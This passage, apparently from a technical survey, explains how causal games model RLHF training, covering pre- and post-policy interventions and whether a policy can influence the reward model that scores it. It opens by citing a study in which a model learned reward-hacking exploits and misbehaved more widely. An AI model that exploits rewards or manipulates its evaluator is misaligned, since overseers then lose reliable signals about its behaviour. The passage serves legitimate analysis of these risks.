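In Anthropic's study of production training, when the training instructions presented the exploits as acceptable, the model still learned to use them, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Training with and without those instructions would look the same in a game that includes only the exploits and their rewards. Treating the learner as an optimiser is therefore reasonable for predicting which behaviour training reinforces, but not for predicting how that behaviour will generalise.

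### Causal games

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) presents a notation that can represent several of these extensions together. A *causal game* is a diagram with a node for each chance event, decision and payoff, and arrows for the causal links between them. Its *mechanised* version gives every node a second node, which holds the rule that determines the first node's value. This rule is the player's decision rule if the first node is a decision, and a set of fixed probabilities otherwise.

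Further arrows show which rules each player takes into account when choosing its own. In iterative RLHF, the policy's rule and the reward model's rule depend on each other. Standard causal models assume that such rules are independent.

These further arrows can only point to decision rules, so what the policy can influence depends on how one draws the reward model. If the score is an ordinary payoff with fixed probabilities, the policy cannot change the scoring rule. To represent retraining, one must make the reward model a player whose decision is the score. To represent interference, one must make the reward model's parameters an ordinary variable that the policy's actions can affect. A person's changing preferences can be another such variable, placed between the policy's output and the evaluator's grade.

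The main addition is a distinction between *post-policy* and *pre-policy* interventions. A post-policy intervention changes what a player does after all the players have chosen their policies, so nobody adapts to it. A pre-policy intervention happens before they choose, and the other players respond to it.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, who decides whether to go to university. An automated hiring system observes only the worker's education. If someone secretly forces the worker to attend, the worker's expected payoff lies between −1.5 and 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. If a lottery openly decides who attends, a degree doesn't indicate whether the worker is hard-working, so the system's best response is to hire everyone, which gives the worker an expected payoff of 4.25.

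The same distinction separates myopic from foresighted training. In the running example, consider what score the policy would get for the best output, y = 2:

| Intervention | Weight w | Score for y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-policy, from y ≈ 3.96 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| Post-policy, from y ≈ −1.33 | −0.27 | −0.53 |
| Post-policy, from the degenerate solution | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-policy | 5 | 10 |

A myopic update evaluates y = 2 with the current weight, as a post-policy intervention does. A leading policy picks the pre-policy intervention with the highest payoff. The difference between 1.58 and 10 is the policy's effect on the rule that scores it. The post-policy question has three answers because the simultaneous game has three equilibria, and Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a causal question as the whole set.

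The notation can also show that an influence is absent. Hammond and colleagues give a graphical test for whether one rule can affect a player's best choice of another. In offline RLHF, the reward model's data come from the starting policy, so no path leads from the trained policy to the reward model's loss. The test therefore removes the arrow from the policy's rule to the reward model's rule, whatever numerical values the game uses.

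The players also don't have to be perfect optimisers. The framework describes each player by a *rationality relation*, which lists the rules it might adopt in response to the others. The usual relation lists best responses, but it could instead list every rule within a small margin of the best, or the rules that a particular training procedure tends to produce. This last option accommodates Turner's objection if researchers can find out which rules training produces.

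Causal games do not model the training process. Hammond and colleagues note that other formalisms may be better suited to the details of an optimisation procedure. A causal game can show that a policy could affect its scoring rule and what would follow at each equilibrium, but not whether gradient steps will reach an equilibrium, or which one.
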